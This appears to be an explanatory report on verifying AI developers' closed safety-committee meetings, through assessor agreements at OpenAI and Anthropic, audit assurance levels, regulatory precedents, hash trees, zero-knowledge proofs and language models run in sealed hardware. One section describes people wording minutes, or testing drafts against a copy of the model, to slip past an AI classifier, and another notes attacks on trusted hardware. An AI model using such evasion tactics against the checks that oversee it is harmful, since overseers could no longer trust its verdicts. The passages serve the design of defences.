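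OpenAI can ask for redactions and publication delays. Apollo's terms, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a broader ground for removal, "intellectual property and other non-public information". Transluce must also give OpenAI its report before release and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both groups can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

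A delay can protect an unrepaired weakness, but a bare statement that a meeting kept to its list would not describe one.

Apollo also may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo could look for the gap in the test logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

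The rule reasonably guards against passing remarks that may be wrong or out of context, but it would work badly for closed meetings. If an employee who had briefed the directors told an assessor that the directors had discussed a forbidden topic, the assessor would probably find no independent proof unless the company had recorded the session. Publication would then depend on the company confirming its own board's breach.

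The main terms for the assessors with the most detailed public agreements compare as follows.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
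| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, with listed exceptions | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |

### Critics of the OpenAI program

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall well short of this, and Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved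 contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It also pointed out that outside researchers had only six days on site, over three visits, for the Hugging Face investigation, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they worked closely with the earlier outside investigators and know what those investigators needed.

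The criticism most relevant to boards, made by thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. This partly answers the complaint about staff, although OpenAI still decides whom assessors can speak to. Transluce will at least publish which of its requests the company declined. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why the access is narrower than Altman promised.

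### Do any of these terms reach the boardroom?

None of the published terms gives an assessor the right to attend board meetings or read board papers. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, covers only models and the people who build them, including model checkpoints, source code, technical documentation, and talks with researchers and engineers.

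Anthropic's terms are less clear. Board papers are not among the three exclusions, so METR could ask for them. But METR's access matches that of the risk assessment teams, and employees at that level do not usually see a board's papers or attend its meetings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a wider role for embedded evaluators in general, who could "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed". Some of those decisions presumably reach the board, so a future agreement could build on this language.

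Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee for a decision, directly if necessary. This gives the directors information that does not come only from management, which partly answers the worry that they depend on the company for what they know. The same appeal route would create a conflict of interest if an assessor ever had to vouch for the committee's own meetings, because the directors would decide how much of their own conduct the assessor could see. An attorney general would be better suited to decide those disputes.

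The findings could also provide a small test of the committee's record. Transluce will know when it delivered the findings, so a reviewer could later check whether the minutes after that date mention them. If the record omits such a conspicuous document, it would be a poor basis for any attestation.

### What would a stronger audit need?

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

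| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on what the company provides, with conclusions mainly about particular systems | The peak of existing practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
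| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller check of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels measure something slightly different from the accountants' grades. An auditor giving reasonable assurance considers the possibility of fraud by the client but accepts some risk of missing it, while AAL-4 would require the auditor to rule out any deception large enough to matter. For a board meeting, that would include ruling out private calls between the directors, which seems close to impossible.

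Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would come closer to board discussions than the terms developers have so far accepted. They want audits to cover how a company makes safety decisions, and they say auditors should have access to governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it aims for. A safety committee's minutes would naturally count as governance records. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. One cleared person listening to a recording in OpenAI's offices would fit this description well.

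They also recommend that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when those no longer hold. An attestation about a past meeting would not become outdated the way a test of a constantly changing model does, but it should lapse if, for example, someone discovers a second, unrecorded session on the same day.

### Two board committees under government supervision

In two older cases, the US government reached further into company boards than AI developers' agreements with assessors do. The first followed a failed attestation. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor for its privacy program. PwC, an accounting firm, reported that Facebook's controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance over the two years to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned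 that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, but the public could not have learned this from the report.

The FTC's 2019 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, tried to fix this. It made Facebook create a privacy committee of independent directors. An outside assessor must report to that committee every quarter and base its assessments on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing rather than mainly on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook's chief executive must also personally certify compliance, and could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

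When the FTC proposed tightening the order in 2023, it cited gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found. But the assessor examines the privacy program and reports to the directors, much as the auditors under the White House Accord are to do with safety controls, and nobody under the order attests to what the directors discuss.

The second case concerns American defense contractors with foreign owners. To handle classified information, such a company often has to sign a security agreement with the Defense Department and set up a Government Security Committee of its board. The members are outside directors whom the government approves, along with officers who hold security clearances. Their job is to keep classified and export-controlled information away from the foreign owner. The department's model agreement requires the committee to discuss such information in closed sessions and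 keep accurate minutes. Each year, the company files a report on its compliance, and officials meet the committee to review it.

These officials have clearances, so the company can't cite secrecy as a reason not to discuss the arrangements with them. They also have a strong sanction, because a contractor that loses its clearance loses its classified work. AI developers that sell to the government could face similar conditions if officials chose to impose them. But a Government Security Committee exists to stop secrets from getting out, whereas a scope check would look for matters that directors had no good reason to keep confidential. Officials would need a new instruction and a published list before they could use the same access for a scope check.

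### Who chooses and pays the signer?

A developer that picks and pays its own assessor can replace one who reports too much. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need to be independent and must not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

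Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI still has power over who comes in, because it reviews each person for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anyone who will hear about unfixed weaknesses needs some screening, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent questioner. It would be safer to let the company object only on stated security grounds and have someone else decide whether the objection is sound.

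Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does lack these definitions. Desai's example of a conflict is an evaluator who helped design the controls under review. The equivalent for a closed meeting would be a law firm that drafted the list of permitted topics and then attested that its client had kept to it.

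Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that inspects auditors of American listed companies. The new body could withdraw the accreditation of an audit firm that signed off carelessly.

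Vouching for a board committee costs very little compared with evaluating models. The signer needs a security clearance or its equivalent, good judgment and perhaps 24 hours of listening a year, but no computing power or large technical team. A foundation, a public agency or a small levy on all the developers could easily cover the fee. The FTC's arrangement with Facebook shows that a regulator can control the appointment even when the company pays.

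A fixed term of several years would make it harder to punish the signer for an unwelcome finding, whoever pays. A company that ended the appointment early could be required to publish its reason and let the signer respond. Similarly, American listed companies that change their financial auditor must already disclose any recent disagreements with it. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it accepts their account.

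## Can cryptography or sealed hardware prove it without revealing the content?

Cryptography can prove that nobody has changed a committee's record since a given date, without showing anyone the record. It helps less with the scope claim, because a person or a model still has to judge what each entry is about. Cryptography also can't prove that the record is complete.

The main attraction of cryptography or sealed hardware is that fewer people have to be trusted with the secrets. Someone who sits in on a closed meeting to vouch for it can also leak what was said. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) recounts how the poet Goethe left his secret minimum price for a work with his lawyer, who told the publisher.

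### Fixing the record with a hash tree

The basic tool is a hash function, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit code. The same text always gives the same code, changing one word gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

A company could use hashes to make a cryptographic commitment to its minutes. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment must reveal nothing about the text (hiding) and prevent anyone from later passing off a different text as the original (binding).

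If the company hashed its minutes as one document, it would later have to reveal all of them or none. A hash tree lets it reveal one entry at a time. Suppose the invented safety committee meets again and the secretary writes four entries:

- Entry 1: the results of the repeated cyber tests.
- Entry 2: progress on repairing the weight storage.
- Entry 3: "Release approved: no".
- Entry 4: legal advice on the incident report.

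The secretary then builds the tree, writing H for the hash function:

1. Choose a separate salt, a long random number, for each entry, and hash the two together. This gives four codes, from h₁ = H(s₁, entry 1) to h₄ = H(s₄, entry 4).
2. Hash the codes in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
3. Hash those two codes to get the root: H(h₁₂, h₃₄).
4. Publish the root the same day, with a timestamp, in a public log that the company cannot edit.

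Six months later, the company reveals the third entry by giving the reader its text, the salt s₃, and the codes h₄ and h₁₂. The reader calculates h₃ from the text and salt, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the entry is the one the secretary wrote. If someone has changed "no" to "yes", the result won't match. The reader learns nothing about what the other three entries say. For a record of 480 entries, the reader would need only nine such codes, or 288 bytes.

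The salt matters because some entries are easy to guess. Suppose the company had left out the salts and revealed the fourth entry first. The reader would have received h₃ to check that entry, and could then have hashed "Release approved: yes" and "Release approved: no" to see which gave h₃, revealing the committee's decision. With a random 256-bit salt, the reader would also have to guess the salt, which is practically impossible. The company must keep the salts safe, because it can't open an entry without its salt.

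This strongly protects the integrity claim, but only once the company publishes the root. If the secretary waits until the directors approve the minutes, that could leave three months for undetected changes. It would be better to publish one root for the draft on the day of the meeting and another for the approved text, so that a reviewer with access could compare the two versions.

A dishonest company could also publish roots for both an honest and a sanitized version of the minutes, then open whichever suited it. To prevent this, the company could commit to one root, signed by every director, for each version of each meeting's minutes, in a log where everyone sees the same list.

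Outsiders also can't detect a change if the company never opens any of its commitments, though a court might be able to order it to. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022) studies what US courts can make individuals do in criminal cases. It concludes that a court can generally order someone to open a commitment and can verify the result, but can't verify in the same way whether someone has made a commitment as ordered. Similarly, a judge could check that the text of the minutes matches the root, but the match would not show that the secretary had committed to an honest account.

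### Signatures that survive redaction

An ordinary digital signature covers a whole document, so removing a single word invalidates the signature. A redactable signature stays valid after someone removes passages in an agreed way. In one simple method, the directors sign the root of the hash tree instead of the text.

The company could then publish the first and third entries with their salts, and put the codes h₂ and h₄ in place of the other two. Anyone could rebuild the root and check the directors' signatures, which would confirm that the published text is what the directors signed and show where entries were withheld. If the signature also covered the number of entries, the company could not drop one without leaving a visible gap.

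METR checked by hand that Anthropic had marked every redaction in its 2025 risk report. A redactable signature would let any reader check this. But METR also judged whether the redactions were justified, and a signature can't do that. A reader who sees only h₂ can't tell whether the hidden entry is about the storage weakness or a hostile newspaper article.

The secretary could make the redactions more informative by splitting each entry into a label, such as "unrepaired security weakness", and the full text, and giving each part its own salt. The company could then reveal the label and keep the text secret.

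### Proving that every label is permitted

Even the labels may be sensitive, since a rival could use them to predict releases. A zero-knowledge proof would let the company show that every label is on the permitted list without revealing the labels.

Cui (2019), in *Application of Zero-Knowledge Proof in Resolving Disputes of Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, explains zero-knowledge proofs with two balls that differ only in color and a friend who is color-blind. The friend shows one ball, puts both behind her back, then shows a ball again and asks whether she switched them. Someone who sees the colors can always answer correctly. If the balls were the same color, that person would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million (1/2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colors differ,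 but she still doesn't know what they are.

Computers can replace the repeated questions with a single file that anyone can check. For the minutes, the company would prove that it knows a set of texts, labels and salts that produce the published root, and that every label is on the permitted list P. It could instead prove that a named official signed each entry.

But the proof will still work if the secretary uses a permitted label wrongly, for example by labelling the newspaper article "unrepaired security weakness". Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, stress that these proofs need unambiguous data and a precise statement that both sides have agreed beforehand, and that the result is meaningless if the data is false. "Every label is on this list" is precise enough to prove, but "every discussion was about a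 permitted topic" isn't, because it depends on how someone interprets the discussion.

The scope claim would be much more credible if an independent official read each text before signing its label. But outsiders would then depend on a person with access, and they would learn nearly as much from that official's ordinary attestation as from the proof. The proof would mainly stop the company from later substituting entries the official had never approved.

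Bamberger and colleagues also warn that proofs that are easy to produce could encourage excessive secrecy. A company might offer a proof when it could safely have released the text.

### A system built for secret court orders

The closest detailed design is for checking electronic surveillance. American police can obtain a court order that makes a company such as Google hand over a user's data. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out, then forget to unseal them. The public therefore can't easily tell whether the police complied with the orders. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest.

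Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system in which the judge, the police and the company each post information to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

1. The judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police send the company a request for data. They post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it complies with the order.
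3. The company sends the data. It posts a commitment to its response and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. Members of the public check the proofs. When the seal expires, they can ask the judge to open the order and confirm that it matches the original commitment.

Frankle and colleagues built and timed some of the proofs the system would need. One kind shows that two commitments contain the same information, such as an email address that appears in both the judge's order and the police request. Another shows that a commitment matches one of up to 1,000 others without revealing which, so the public can't identify the judge. They tested messages of up to 1,232 bytes, or roughly 200 words, on a 16-core computer.

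| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Time to create a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Time to check that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Time to check a match hidden among 100 to 1,000 commitments | 40 to 338 milliseconds |
| Storage for the keys that create all three kinds of proof tested | About 1 gigabyte |

This overhead would be trivial for a safety committee that met once a month. Setup would need more care, because anyone who kept the random data used to generate the keys could later forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several reputable institutions generate the keys together, because one honest participant is then enough to prevent forgery. A company should not generate the keys alone, but an auditor and a regulator could take part. Some other proof systems need no secret setup.

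The design also lets courts add up their figures without revealing them to one another. Each judge splits a number into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts, which jointly calculate the total. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part took less than 20 seconds. The six companies that signed the White House Accord could use a similar method to publish the total number of releases their committees had delayed without disclosing each company's number.

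But the system relies on people to log events honestly, and Frankle and colleagues say technology alone can't enforce that. They expect the participants to watch one another. If the police committed to one request and sent the company a different one, the company could tell the judge. If the police and the company colluded, they could post nothing or a false but consistent story, and the proofs would not expose them. A judge would then have to notice the missing records if the data later became evidence in court.

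A united board is like the colluding police and company. Everyone who knows about an unrecorded discussion may want to hide it, and there is no judge's order to check the record against. The system would therefore work less well for a board than for the courts, even though the mathematics is the same.

### Should the list itself be secret?

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose a way to prove that secret records follow rules that are also secret. Their design prevents back-dating, allows public audits and makes people accountable for deleting records. Canetti and colleagues show how someone can commit to hidden rules for a sale or auction, prove that the rules have certain properties, and later prove that they followed the rules.

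An AI developer could use cryptography or sealed hardware if one item on its list of permitted topics were sensitive, such as a classified threat. But outsiders usually need to read the list to judge the claim that directors kept to it, because a company could truthfully prove that its directors followed a secret list that permitted every topic. It would be better to publish the list in general terms and hide only the few details that need protection.

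### A model that reads the minutes in sealed hardware

A label's reliability depends on the judgment behind it. Another approach is to have a language model make that judgment by reading the full text where no person can see it.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Cui describes a lawsuit over the painkiller Vioxx in which its maker, Merck, claimed legal privilege for about 30,000 documents. A judge read them all in two weeks and ruled that one copy of a document was privileged while exact duplicates were not. A second review, of about 2,600 documents, took three months and cost $400,000. Cui suggests using machine learning to identify privileged documents so that the opposing side doesn't have to read them.

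In principle, a company could use cryptography to run the model on encrypted minutes or to prove that it had run the model correctly, but this is still slow for large models. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the reported overhead of cryptographic methods at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word) and use a trusted execution environment instead.

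A trusted execution environment separates a program and its memory from the rest of the computer, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change them. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and uses a secret key stored inside it to sign the hash, together with a fresh random number from whoever is checking. The signature shows which program is running, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.

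*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how a regulator could use such a system to check whether a company stores customer data safely. The two sides agree on a model, its exact instructions and the only permitted outputs, "YES" and "NO". The model examines the company's code and databases, and the regulator learns only the answer.

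A check of minutes could work in much the same way:

1. The company and the regulator agree on the model, the list of permitted topics and the instructions.
2. The hardware loads the program, and both sides check the chip's signature.
3. The company sends the minutes in encrypted form. The program decrypts them inside the hardware and confirms that they match the published root.
4. The model compares each entry with the list.
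5. The program releases a verdict, with a signature that links it to the model, the instructions and the root. It then erases the minutes.

Without the link to the root, the company could show the model a cleaner set of minutes. Duddu and He's design includes signatures of this kind, which a regulator can check without seeing the private text.

Researchers have built prototypes for related tasks. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on a small Llama model inside Amazon's sealed hardware, without requiring the developer to reveal the model or the auditor to reveal the test questions. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip.

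Even at those prices, checking 480 entries in the minutes would cost only about $28 if each needed 1,000 tokens, though the prototype would take about three days. Newer hardware can also protect graphics chips, and Duddu and He cite tests in which this protection added less than 7% to the cost of running a model.

Duddu and He also found that a model in sealed hardware can still leak private information through its answers. A fixed yes-or-no verdict can reveal little, but an observer might learn something from how long the model takes to answer, so their program always generates the same number of tokens. The regulator should also have to fix its questions in advance, because with enough yes-or-no questions it could reconstruct much of the meeting.

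### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose the committee's detailed minutes have 40 entries for each of its 12 meetings a year, or 480 in total. Five of these are off limits. The model detects 90% of off-limits entries and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. These rates are invented, and nobody appears to have published a test of a model on this task.

On average, the model will flag 4.5 of the five forbidden entries (5 × 0.9) and 23.75 of the 475 permitted ones (475 × 0.05). Only about 16% of its flags will be correct (4.5 ÷ 28.25), so an outsider who treated every flag as a violation would usually be wrong.

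A single verdict on the whole record would be even less useful. If the program returned "no" whenever the model flagged any entry, a clean record would almost never pass, because the model would wrongly flag about 24 of its 480 entries. The following table shows the results for better models, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Forbidden entries detected | Permitted entries wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct, with five forbidden entries | Chance that a clean record gets no flags |
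|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 16% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 0.5% | 68% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 95% |

Models are improving quickly, so they may reach error rates this low in clear cases. But a better model can't find the correct answer if the list doesn't settle the question, as in the Illinois dispute over the city hall discussion.

The model would be more useful for choosing what a person reads. In the original example, the program could send the 28 or so flagged entries to a cleared reviewer, who would not need to read the other 450. If the reviewer judged the flagged entries correctly, the chance of finding at least one of the five violations would be almost 100%, or 90% if there were only one violation. This would expose far less of the record than a full human review, though someone outside the company would still see some secrets.

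### Minutes worded to pass

A secretary who knows that a model will read the minutes can tailor the wording to it. The secretary might record the discussion of the newspaper article as "The Committee considered external communications related to security." The secretary could also run drafts through a copy of the model until one passed.

Shumailov and colleagues note that, in practice, fully verifying the program requires an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledge that open models let attackers prepare misleading inputs in advance.

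The hash tree is a partial defense. The company could publish the root before the regulator chooses one of several approved models at random. The secretary would then have to write minutes that fooled all of the models, and couldn't revise the text after the root was published. But wording that misleads one model may well mislead the others, and a person too.

Giving the model more than the minutes would also help. The program could read the slides and agenda, compare the times of the entries, and reject any entry too vague to classify, such as "The Committee received an update on model evaluations." If the company kept a sealed recording, the model could read a transcript instead of the minutes, and the secretary's wording would no longer matter. Directors could still speak in code, and transcription mistakes would cause more false alarms.

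### Can outsiders trust the hardware?

The signature on the verdict proves little if someone can break into the hardware or copy its key. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack, including memory aliasing, which makes a processor treat two addresses as the same piece of memory. Side-channel attacks infer what a chip is processing from its timing, power use or electromagnetic signals. Duddu and He exclude these from the threats their design must withstand.

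Graphics chips have had additional weaknesses. In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues wrote that, unlike protected processors, Nvidia's H100 and H200 did not keep data in their own memory confidential. Operators also had to take burdensome precautions, such as switching the chips off and on between uses, to make sure no data remained.

A thief might attack the system to read the minutes, and a dishonest company might attack it to forge a clean verdict. The company could most easily tamper with hardware in its own building, so a third party should host it. But the host would then hold a machine that processes the company's secrets, which makes theft more worrying.

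Everyone also has to trust the chip manufacturer, because it certifies the keys in its chips. Duddu and He's prototype relies on Intel and Nvidia. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and signed the Accord, so it would be an awkward choice to help verify the signatories' committee meetings.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on hardware from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break every system whose result outsiders wanted to see. But a thief would need to break only one to read the minutes, so the extra protection against forgery weakens secrecy.

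### Words that nobody recorded

The three methods support the claims as follows.

| Method | Integrity claim | Scope claim | Completeness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree with a public timestamp | Proved for any entry the company opens, from the date of publication | Someone must read the entries | Not proved |
| Zero-knowledge proof about labels | Ties the labels to the published root | Proved for the labels, but not for the discussions | Not proved |
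| Model in sealed hardware | Shows that the model read the committed record, if the hardware is secure | Depends on a fallible judgment | Not proved |

No method can prove that a record is complete, because each starts with a record that somebody has already made. If the secretary leaves the newspaper article out of the minutes, the hash tree will preserve the incomplete minutes, every label can still be permitted, and even a perfect model will find nothing wrong.

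A recorder that signs audio as it captures it would help reveal later edits. Balan and colleagues note that some cameras contain tamper-resistant chips that sign each photograph. A similar chip in a boardroom microphone could sign and timestamp the audio every few seconds, so nobody could cut out ten minutes without leaving a gap. The signatures would cover only what the microphone picked up while it was on, not directors' private calls.

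Cryptography could also help outsiders check whether the record omits something the committee received. For example, Transluce could post a cryptographic commitment to its findings on the day it delivers them to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could then use the kind of proof Frankle and colleagues tested to show that its record contains the same document, without revealing any of it. This would work for anything an outsider knows the committee received, but not for a topic the directors raised themselves.

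### Does any board use such a system?

No company board appears to use any of these methods to prove what it discussed. The closest research is in other settings, and most of it is at an early stage. In MIT CSAIL's (2018) announcement of the court-order system, Stephen Smith, a federal judge whose proposals had inspired the system, said he hoped court administrators would adopt the idea once the "proof of concept becomes reality". *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* describes another prototype, which would let a defense expert check police claims about investigative software without seeing the software.

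Some of these methods are closer to practical use than others. Zero-knowledge proofs still lack a widely adopted standard, according to Balan and colleagues, so a company would need specialists to build the system and others to check it. A model in sealed hardware would need testing on realistic minutes before anyone could rely on its results. Hash trees and digital signatures are ordinary technology, and a corporate secretary with suitable software could publish a hash tree's root within minutes of a meeting.
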